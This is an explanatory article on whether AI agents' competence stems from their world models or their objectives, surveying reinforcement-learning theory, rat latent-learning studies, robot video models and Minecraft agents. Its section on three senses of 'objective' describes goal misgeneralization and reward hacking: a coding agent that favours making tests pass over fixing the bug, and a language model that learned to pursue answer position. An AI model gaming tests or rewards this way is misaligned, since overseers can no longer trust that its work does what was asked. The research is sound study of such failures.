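# How Much Goal-Directed Behavior Comes from the World Model Rather Than the Objective

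## What are a world model and an objective, and how do they combine?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot that fetches parts, or a language model that edits files and runs commands. To pursue a goal well, an agent needs an objective, which is whatever its behavior aims at. It also needs a world model, which is a way to predict what will happen next, including what its own actions will cause. A chess program's objective is to win, and its world model covers how the pieces move and perhaps how the opponent is likely to reply.

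An agent's world model and objective are easy to confuse from outside. An agent can do damage because it has the wrong objective or because it predicts the consequences of its actions badly. It can also become far more effective by learning more about its surroundings, even if its objective stays the same. How much each contributes therefore matters when judging an AI system that has caused harm and when testing what a system can do.

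Philosophers explained human action in a similar way long before anyone built such agents. Michael Smith's *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) summarizes the view of David Hume's followers that an action is a bodily movement caused by a desire for things to be a certain way and a belief that the movement has a suitable chance of making them so. The most widely held family of theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) includes belief in the definition of desire itself. In the more refined version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A woman who wants a mango walks to the fridge if she believes there is one inside, and to the shop if she believes there is not. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to the good, to attention or to learning from reward. The definition also has trouble with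 some cases, such as a nervous tennis player who starts serving a certain way because he believes it will cause a double fault, even though he doesn't want to fault. The terms "world model" and "objective" keep the distinction between belief and desire but leave open whether a machine has desires.

### Policies, rewards and planning

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it has observed. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely.

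*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation of the transition function whose error stays within some bound. The paper distinguishes this from a looser usage, in which a world model is only a representation of the environment's present state. A map of a room would meet the looser definition, but the stricter one also requires the agent to predict where it will end up if it turns left.

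Planning means using a world model and a goal to work out a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues recover the world model from a policy and a goal, which is how they prove that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model.

### The value formula

How do predictions and rewards combine into a choice? The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

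V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Let r be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ gives the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so V = r + γPV. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

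V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents this result as splitting value into the dynamics of the environment and the reward signal. The inverse matrix, called the successor representation, equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, so each entry is the expected number of visits to one state after starting from another, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is the expected visits to each state multiplied by the reward there, summed over all states. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, however much the agent knows. An agent with the right rewards can still rank its options wrongly if its expectations about visits are wrong.

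The first factor reflects the agent's own behavior as well as the world, because P depends on the policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes P as the average probability that an action leads to the next state, weighted by how likely the policy is to pick each action. As long as the policy stays fixed, one can calculate the values for a new reward without relearning anything about the environment. But the optimal policy changes along with the reward, and the old successor matrix does not straightforwardly reveal the new one, as *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes. The formula therefore separates two inputs to a calculation without showing how much of the resulting behavior comes from each.

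### A shortcut across a flower bed

Suppose an agent stands at one side of a garden and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a gate at the other side. All other states give 0, the episode ends at the gate, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent knows a gravel path that takes 10 steps, so the value of taking it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. There is also a flower bed, but the agent's world model predicts a solid hedge behind it, so the predicted value of going that way is 0.

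Now the agent learns that the hedge has a gap. Crossing the bed takes 2 steps and has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent tramples the flowers. Its reward r still contains the same single 1, but its estimate of P for the policy "cross the bed" has changed. As a result, the discounted number of visits to the gate that it expects from that policy rose from 0 to 0.81.

This agent tramples the flowers because it is indifferent to them, but an agent that dislikes stepping on flowers could do the same out of ignorance. Suppose a second agent's reward also includes a penalty of 1 for stepping on flowers. If it knows what grows in the bed, it values the shortcut at −0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09 and keeps to the gravel. (Any penalty above about 0.51 would be enough.) If its world model represents the bed as bare soil, it values the shortcut at 0.81 and walks across. An onlooker who sees only the footprints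 can't tell whether the cause was indifference or ignorance. Information about the flowers would send the second agent back to the path but would not change the first agent's behavior.

### Where a language-model agent gets its knowledge and its aims

Both garden agents have a reward and a world model that we can write down separately. A current language-model agent acquires whatever objective and world model it has through several stages of training.

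The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Training maximizes the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log-probability the model assigns to each actual token given the tokens before it. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this produces broad world knowledge but does not ensure that the model follows instructions. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised fine-tuning applies the same formula to demonstrated answers, which makes it a form of behavioral cloning, or copying recorded actions.

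*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows how much prediction training can precede any task reward. The developers pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, a stage that supplies "most of its knowledge" and takes most of the computing power. Mid-training used the same prediction objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including long documents and records of agents at work. The developers introduced a task reward only after these 17 trillion tokens, when they trained separate copies of the model by RL in five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In each domain, the model acted in an environment such as a sandboxed computer or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the update made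 successful behavior more likely. The developers then merged the copies into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

Roughly, pretraining supplies the world model and post-training supplies the objective, but the stages overlap in both directions. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) point out that pretraining data usually contains almost no agent interactions, so a pretrained model must learn to predict the effects of its own commands mostly from documents people wrote about software. Their mid-training recipe at NVIDIA adds agent records, which make up about a tenth of the tokens. The model is trained to choose the next action in these records and uses the computer's responses only as context, because training on the responses as well made later results worse.

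A model's goals may come partly from pretraining. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that post-training was meant to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is correct, the text that teaches a model how the world works also teaches it to simulate characters with goals of their own.

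### Three senses of "objective"

For systems like these, "objective" can mean at least three things. The training reward is the score that RL uses to adjust the agent. The instructed goal is the task stated in the agent's input, such as "fix the bug in this program". The internal goal is the outcome that best explains the trained agent's choices across situations. For example, a coding agent might receive its training reward whenever the tests pass and be instructed to fix a bug, but across many cases favor whatever makes the tests pass, even if the bug remains.

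The garden agents planned with the reward itself. Most trained networks don't, because the reward is used to adjust the network during training and is usually absent once the agent is deployed. The reward also covers only the situations that occur in training, so a network can end up with any internal goal that leads to well-rewarded behavior in those situations, whatever behavior that goal would cause in others.

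In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent's capabilities can carry over to new situations when its goal does not. They describe capabilities as roughly an understanding of the environment's dynamics, and goals as corresponding to the reward function. They trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, where it earned 10 points for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

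This can happen even when the training data is not completely ambiguous. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples in a grid world with monsters, where shields gave protection but never any reward. Agents trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. These agents had been rewarded for eating apples, so their training data included evidence that apples were the goal, but pursuing shields had worked well enough during training.

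Agents trained with the same reward and procedure can still develop different internal goals. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it sees. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most still navigated competently. An agent's preference depended largely on which color channel of the image its network had happened to use to detect the target.

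Training history also affects what an agent prefers. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek one colored shape and then, in most cases, a second. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second stage, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

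A language model's goal can also differ from its reward. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was A learned to pursue the answer's position, even though the reward was correct for every training question.

Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Nothing in the training required the choices to be that consistent, so the idea of an internal goal has some predictive value in these small mazes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) nonetheless argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either by inferring goals from behavior or by looking for them as distinct states inside a model. The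 objection is stronger for a language model working on open-ended tasks, where several goals may explain the same choices equally well, than for an agent choosing between two shapes.

### Agents without separate parts

Some agents keep predictions and goals separate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one called PlaNet, which learns a transition model and a reward model separately. It generates many possible sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, and scores the predicted results with the reward model. An engineer could improve either model alone, but if a planner's reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model makes the planner more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

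Many other agents learn by model-free RL, which adjusts a policy or value estimates directly from experience without building an explicit model of the environment. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a passage in Sutton and Barto's standard RL textbook that compares model-free learning to habit. The passage reserves the psychologists' term "goal-directed" for behavior that depends on knowing how actions relate to their consequences. The comparison works for simple cases. A tic-tac-toe program that searches through possible moves and one that looks up each move in a table may play identically, but only the searching program can adapt at once if the rules change. The comparison is less convincing for large networks. A commenter on the post pointed to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which reached a very high standard at complex video games through model-free training and still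 look fairly goal-directed.

A single network may learn to predict and plan without having a part built for either. Ngo and colleagues cite a car-racing experiment in which agents trained only by model-free RL learned to predict the outcomes of their actions as a by-product. They also cite evidence of implicit planning that carried over to harder problems than those in training. They considered it an open question how far existing networks do this. When a network does, its predictions and its goal may be stored in the same weights, and further training meant to change one can also change the other.

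## Can an agent become competent before it is given a goal?

When a network stores its predictions and goals in the same weights, researchers can't remove the goals to see how much competence is left, but they can control the order in which an agent learns. If it learns about its surroundings before it is given a goal, whatever it can do as soon as it gets the goal must depend largely on what it already knew. Psychologists tried this with rats almost a century ago.

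### Rats in an unrewarded maze

In *The effect of the introduction of reward upon the maze performance of rats* (1929), Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of six units and counted an error whenever a rat entered a dead end. One group found food at the end every day. Two other groups at first found no food there and ate later in their home cages. Food was added to the maze on the third day for one of these groups and on the seventh for the other. Their errors barely fell before they first found food in the maze, but dropped sharply on the days after.

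Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik used a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units in *Introduction and removal of reward, and maze performance in rats* (1930). One group of hungry rats always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. By the next day, after only one rewarded run, the third group had caught up with the rats that always found food, which had had eleven. According to *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, the third group went on to run even faster.

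Blodgett called this latent learning, meaning learning that doesn't show in behavior until the animal has a reason to use it. Ormrod (2008) presents the result as a reason to doubt Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that animals learn a response because reward follows it.

Behaviorists objected that the maze was never free of reward. The experimenter took each rat out at the end, and *Tell me why* attributes the slight improvement of the never-fed group to this small reward. Clark Hull's theory, described in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, explained behavior through quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive. In such a theory, small rewards could build up the right habits, and food could then raise the incentive to act on them. This explanation still separates what a rat has learned from what makes it use the learning, but it assumes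 the rat learns responses rather than a model of the maze.

Later experiments removed some of the hidden rewards. In 1949 John Seward gave rats 30 minutes to explore a T-maze with one white arm and one black arm, and didn't take them out when they reached the end of an arm. When he then put food in one arm, they learned to choose that arm much faster than rats that had never explored the maze. In 1952 Bendig took rats that weren't hungry and trained them to escape from water through a maze that also contained food. Once they were hungry, the rats that had made more trips through the maze learned faster where the food was.

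These experiments make it hard to argue that a rat must be rewarded with food before it can learn its way around, but they can't rule out every other kind of reinforcement. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and counted it as an error to say that latent learning proves reinforcement unnecessary or that behavioral theories could not explain it. Some attempts to repeat Blodgett's result also failed, possibly because the experimenters used dry food instead of wet mash, as he had.

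The evidence is weaker for Tolman's further claim that rats form a "cognitive map" that lets them work out new routes. In the 1940s he and his colleagues trained 56 rats to reach a reward by a winding path, then blocked the path to see whether they would take a direct one. The only light in the room was a lamp behind the reward, so a rat could have headed the right way simply by approaching the lamp. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and found little evidence that rats take such shortcuts.

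Where an animal goes while exploring also matters. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats' unrewarded trials ended at the place where food would later appear. These rats later learned better than rats that had explored for as long but whose trials ended anywhere in the maze. Both groups did better than rats that hadn't explored. In a separate water-maze experiment, rats that had practiced with the platform in a different place were at first slower than untrained rats to find its new location, but they overtook them soon after learning it.

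### Exploring well enough for any reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues worked out how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for every possible goal in a small environment. The environment has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The agent first collects data without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy without interacting with the environment again.

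In this method, the agent gives itself a temporary reward of 1 for reaching a particular state and uses an ordinary RL algorithm to find policies that reach that state often. It does this for every state, then runs a random mixture of all the policies, records which state followed each action, and uses the records to estimate the transition function. When the real reward arrives, the agent plans in this estimated model. It works backward from the last step of an episode, choosing in every state the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later reward.

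Jin and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the agent needs about

S² · A · poly(H) / ε²

episodes of exploration, where poly(H) is a polynomial in the episode length. With high probability, its policy then comes within ε of the best achievable total reward, whichever reward function it receives. They also proved a lower bound of order S²AH²/ε², so no method can do much better as the number of states grows.

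The number of episodes an agent needs grows with S, the number of states, if it knows its reward from the start, and with S² if it must prepare for any reward. With 100 states, an agent that doesn't know its goal therefore needs roughly 100 times as much data. This is because an agent that knows its reward needs only one estimate for each action in each state, the average value of the next state, while an agent preparing for any reward must estimate the probability of each of the S possible next states.

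The guarantee allows the agent to neglect states that any policy would reach only very rarely, because rewards there hardly affect the total. The guarantee is of little direct use to a robot with a camera, because the number of possible images is enormous. The agent explores without the task reward, but it still pursues one temporary goal after another while it gathers data.

### From a reward to a policy without retraining

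Planning afresh for every new reward can be slow. An agent can instead learn long-run predictions in advance, in the form of the successor representation, the table of expected discounted visits that appeared earlier as (I − γP)⁻¹. To choose actions, it needs a version that includes the first action. Let M(s, s′, a) be the expected discounted number of visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. Menezes and colleagues give the following update after each step:

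M(sₜ, s′, aₜ) ← M(sₜ, s′, aₜ) + α [ I(sₜ = s′) + γ M(sₜ₊₁, s′, a′) − M(sₜ, s′, aₜ) ]

Here α is a learning rate, a′ is the next action, and I(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ now and 0 otherwise. The bracket compares the old prediction with the present visit plus the prediction from the next state. No reward appears anywhere in the update. When a reward function R arrives, the agent computes the value of each action as

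Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′), summed over all states s′,

and picks the action with the highest value.

Menezes and colleagues used a neural-network version of this method to simulate latent learning in a 10×10 grid and in a copy of Tolman's maze. After 50 trials without reward, their agents learned to reach a rewarded goal faster than agents rewarded from the first trial. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped more than random or misdirected exploration, as it had with the rats. The simulation may have added to that advantage. For agents whose trials ended at a fixed place, the program also replayed extra experiences of staying at the goal, to imitate the time real rats spent confined there.

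Like the earlier table, M depends on the agent's policy, here its behavior while exploring, and this can lead to poor choices. Suppose a kitchen is one step to the left of a junction. One step to the right is a second junction, where one turn leads to a workshop and the other to a dead end. With γ = 0.9, an agent that took each turn half the time predicts 0.9 discounted visits to the kitchen if it goes left, and 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 to the workshop if it goes right. If the kitchen is then worth 0.5 and the workshop 1, and the episode ends in either, the agent values left at 0.45 and right at 0.405, so it goes to the kitchen. It would get 0.81 by going right and then deliberately turning toward the workshop. The agent undervalues going right because its forecast assumes it will keep wandering, even though its knowledge of the building is correct.

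Successor features extend the idea to environments with too many states to list. The agent describes each state by a vector of features φ(s), such as whether food is present, and learns the expected discounted sum of these features, ψ(s, a). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = φ(s)·w, then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a new task, the agent only needs new weights w. But the resulting values are still those of the old policy, so agents often store successor features for several policies and choose the action with the highest value under any of them.

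Touati and Ollivier dealt with the problem more thoroughly in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). Their method, the forward-backward representation, trains a family of policies, each labeled by a vector z, using a forward network F(s, a, z) and a backward network B(s′). Policy z chooses the action that maximizes F(s, a, z)·z. Training adjusts the networks until F(s, a, z)·B(s′) predicts the discounted visits to s′ under policy z, relative to how common s′ is in the data.

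At test time, someone supplies a reward function r. The agent computes one vector from it, the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the states in its data:

z_r = average of r(s′) B(s′).

Under the policy with this label, the value of an action is the predicted visits multiplied by the reward, which gives

Q(s, a) = average of r(s′) F(s, a, z_r)·B(s′) = F(s, a, z_r)·z_r.

Policy z_r already maximizes this quantity, so it always takes the action with the highest value by its own estimates. Such a policy is optimal if the estimates are exact. To make the agent reach a particular state g, one sets z = B(g). Neither case requires retraining or search.

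Real networks only approximate these predictions, and their accuracy depends on the training data. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), Touati, Rapin and Ollivier reported that forward-backward agents reached about 85% of the performance of agents trained separately for each reward, provided they learned from a good set of recorded experience.

### Robots that learn from video

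Robots can learn much of what they know from video, which records events but not the motor commands behind them. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to fill in missing parts of a clip. The network predicts an abstract description of each missing part rather than its pixels. They then trained a second network on about 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how such descriptions change after a given action.

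The researchers give the robot a task by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The system considers many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph. It carries out the first action and then plans again. Robot arms in laboratories that had contributed no training data successfully picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, with intermediate photographs to guide them through the stages. The training included no task reward, and the system's competence at pursuing the goal came from its predictions.

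As Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, a model of this type has to search for its actions at test time. Their own system at NVIDIA, DreamZero, avoids the search by predicting video and actions together. It starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters, and its predictions follow the rule

P(video, actions | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(actions | past, video).

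The first factor predicts what the cameras will show while the robot carries out the instruction. The second infers the movements that would produce that video. Ye and colleagues call such systems world action models.

DreamZero was trained on about 500 hours of recordings in which people remotely operated a two-armed robot in homes, shops, restaurants and offices. For comparison, vision-language-action models were trained on the same recordings. These models build on networks trained mainly on still images and text, and they output actions without predicting video. On familiar kinds of task in new places with new objects, DreamZero's average task progress was 62.2%, against 27.4% for the best competitor, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. On ten tasks absent from the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%.

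These scores include partial progress, and complete success was much rarer. When Ye and colleagues trained a version for another robot arm and tested it on unfamiliar tasks, it made 49% of the required progress but completed only 22.5% of its attempts. The two competing models completed 12.5% and 7.5%.

The researchers also added 12 minutes of video of people performing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, with no robot actions recorded. DreamZero's progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. That fits the idea that prediction alone can add competence, but the standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points. If the two estimates are independent, the 16-point gain has a standard error of about 13, so it could easily be due to chance.

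### Is prediction the cause?

DreamZero and its competitors differ both in whether they predict video and in what their underlying networks learned before training on robot data. A fairer test holds the network and the data constant. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared two world action models with the same 5-billion-parameter video network, data and amount of training. Both learned to predict video during training, but they differed in whether the part that chooses actions could read the network's representation of the future. Many developers prefer the design without this access because it runs faster. The models' success rates in simulation were as follows.

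| Test | Future visible | Future hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Changes to camera, lighting, layout and other conditions | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, no data about them | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| New tasks, video of them without actions | 69.90 | 5.90 |

The difference would barely have shown up in tests on familiar tasks. Both models were trained on prediction, so the gap between the columns shows only that the action-choosing part benefits from access to a predicted future. The last two rows of the middle column are better evidence about prediction training. The only addition there was training the video part on recordings of the new tasks, without action labels, and success rose from 6.25% to 69.90%. Those recordings showed the tasks being done, though, so the network could learn what success looks like as well as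 how objects move.

The robot can succeed without finishing its picture of the future. A video generator of this type starts from random noise and turns it into clear frames over ten passes. Zhou and colleagues stopped after one pass, when the input for the future frames was still pure noise. On one set of tasks, this single pass beat the model with the hidden future by 8 to 90 points, depending on the test, and the remaining nine passes added at most 1.8. In a version they trained to work from noise, replacing the noise with zeros cut success on new tasks from 97.2% to 9.8%. They attribute this to pretraining, in which the network had learned to work out a future from noise but had never seen zeros in its place. The robot seems to benefit from the network's internal computation about what comes next, even before any picture exists.

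DreamZero (Ye et al.) traced most failures to errors in the generated video, which the robot then carried out accurately. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true if a mistaken expectation is already present in the first pass and the later passes only make it visible.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, found that existing world action models often predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar settings. To improve these predictions, they first trained a video generator on a large collection of manipulation clips with detailed captions. Its predictions then followed robot instructions in 90% of test cases, compared with 4% for the generator they started from. The robot policy they built on it succeeded in 58.5% of attempts at real tasks it had not been specifically trained on.

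Two other designs trained on the same data had success rates of 40.0% and 20.5%. The better one, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model that does not generate video. The weaker one had learned to predict video, but the part that chose its actions had no access to the future frames. So training a model on prediction doesn't guarantee an advantage. The new system also differed from both in its captions and training stages, so we can't attribute its lead to better prediction alone. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, π0.5 scored highest under changed conditions, at 84.4%, but it had received far more training on robot data than most of its competitors.

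### What learning without a goal leaves out

An agent can't learn much about places it never visits. In the theorem for small environments, the agent avoids this problem by seeking out each state in turn. In a large environment, an undirected agent may never come across what a later goal requires, much as random key presses in the video game Minecraft almost never lead to a diamond. More varied training data can help. When Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on 500 hours of varied demonstrations, it made 50% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, compared with 33% after 500 hours of repetitive ones. Even so, the model that Zhou and colleagues tested on new tasks scored near zero until it had seen video of those tasks.

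Goals also played a larger part in the robot evidence than in the rat experiments. The people operating NVIDIA's robot were doing useful tasks, about 42 in an average 4.4-minute recording, so DreamZero learned partly by imitating purposeful behavior (behavioral cloning).

DreamZero's video prediction also depends on the instructed goal. The first factor in its formula contains the instruction but not the robot's next action, so it predicts a future in which someone competent follows the instruction. A world model in the strict sense predicts the result of any action, including a clumsy or pointless one. V-JEPA 2's second network comes closer, because it takes actions as input and its training involved no instructions or rewards. But its 62 hours of robot data also came from human operators, so it had more chance to learn the consequences of movements people choose than of those they avoid.

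## What changes when knowledge improves and the reward stays the same?

Another way to measure how much knowledge contributes to competence is to give several agents the same training reward and vary what they learned beforehand. If the better-prepared agent becomes more competent, the reward can't explain the difference. But researchers rarely change only an agent's knowledge, so the comparison has to account for whatever else changed.

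### One Minecraft reward, several starting points

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather harder materials. A diamond pickaxe comes near the end of this chain. The player first uses wood to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, then mines stone to make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player smelts the ore in a furnace and uses the iron to make an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds. Proficient players usually take more than 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

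In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained agents on Minecraft videos from the web, which don't show what the players pressed. They hired people to play and recorded their keyboard and mouse input. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then used that network to label about 70,000 hours of web video. They trained a second network on the labeled video to predict a player's next action from past frames alone, which is called behavioral cloning.

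The researchers then trained agents with RL from different starting points. All the agents played 10-minute games under the same reward scheme, which gave points for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The wooden and stone items were worth up to 8 points in total, three pieces of iron ore another 4, an iron pickaxe 4, each diamond 8/3 and each diamond pickaxe 8.

| Starting point | Reward after RL | How far the agent got |
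|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks |
| Video pretraining | Near 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Video pretraining, then more cloning of early-game play | 25 | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, but free to drift from the pretrained policy | At most about 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

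People given the same task made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent kept up with them on all but the diamond pickaxe. The agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. Cutting one log requires holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that presses it with probability 1/2 at each step succeeds with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸, and without a success the reward has nothing to reinforce.

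The agents that started from video normally paid a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy:

penalty = ρ · KL(π_pre, π).

Here π_pre is the pretrained policy, π is the policy being trained, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot skills such as crafting a wooden pickaxe while it was learning to collect logs, because those skills weren't yet earning it any reward. Prior knowledge helped only if the agent retained it until it could earn reward by using it.

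The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The agent with random weights had a bonus for varied actions instead of the penalty, and the agent without the penalty used a lower learning rate, the best of the five the researchers tried. Each result comes from a single training run. Even so, these details are unlikely to explain the difference between an agent that can't collect wood and one that mines diamonds.

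### What did the videos teach?

A video of someone chopping down a tree shows that trees yield wood and that people who play this game try to get it. An agent that copies the video can pick up the habit along with the information. So although the training reward was the same, the agents' internal goals may have differed before they earned any reward. This is the main confound in any comparison that relies on human demonstrations.

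In VPT, the pretrained network was trained to predict what a person would do next, not what the game would do next. The network that inferred actions from video was closer to a model of the game's mechanics, but it only supplied labels. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloning network trained on the same recordings. Baker and colleagues think this is because the game's mechanics are much simpler than the range of things people do in it. If so, most of what the pretrained network had to learn from its 70,000 hours of video was about how people play.

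The gain from the second round of cloning is even harder to attribute to new knowledge, because the early-game videos were a subset of those the network had already trained on. Cloning them again produced no new behavior, but the agent made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks. With this extra cloning, the reward reached after RL rose from about 13 to 25. The extra training may have sharpened some skills, but it also made the agent more inclined to do what players do at the start of a game, which RL then rewarded.

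The researchers also tried to steer the agent with text. About 17,000 hours of the videos had captions, and they trained a version of the network to take these as input. Given the sentence "I'm going to collect seeds", it collected more seeds. But when it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the text asked for a weaker wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway, because it had copied the habits of human players, most of whom would do the same.

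The drift penalty also kept those habits in place during RL. Its strength ρ started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 updates, ending at about 0.03. The agent therefore had some incentive throughout training to keep acting like a person playing Minecraft, regardless of which items earned reward.

### Predicting the game as well as copying the players

A better test would give two agents the same demonstrations to copy and train only one of them to predict the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) came close to this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent. It learned only from 2,541 hours of the recorded play that OpenAI had paid for, without playing the game during training.

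The agent's training had three phases. In the first, a network called the world model learned to predict upcoming frames from past frames and the player's actions. In the second, the researchers gave the network a task label, such as "mine iron ore", and trained it to copy players who completed that task and to predict the reward, which was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In the third, the agent practiced inside the world model, which started from a recorded moment and generated what would follow from the agent's actions, while the reward predictor scored the result. RL made actions more likely if they led to more reward than the agent had predicted, and a penalty kept its policy close to the one learned in the second phase.

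For comparison, the researchers trained other agents by cloning alone. One started from scratch and another from Gemma 3, a model with broad pretraining on text and images. They also trained versions without task labels. Each agent then played 1,000 hour-long games. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
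|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch, no task label | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model, no task label | 38.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model, then RL in imagination | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

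Starting from the world model instead of from scratch raised the success rate for getting an iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. Both agents copied the same human play and received the same task labels, so the players' habits can't easily explain the gap. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the agent trained from scratch saw only the clips in which players completed a task, while the world model had trained on the whole collection. Learning to predict this game also helped more than Gemma 3's general knowledge, even though Gemma 3 had far more pretraining than either agent.

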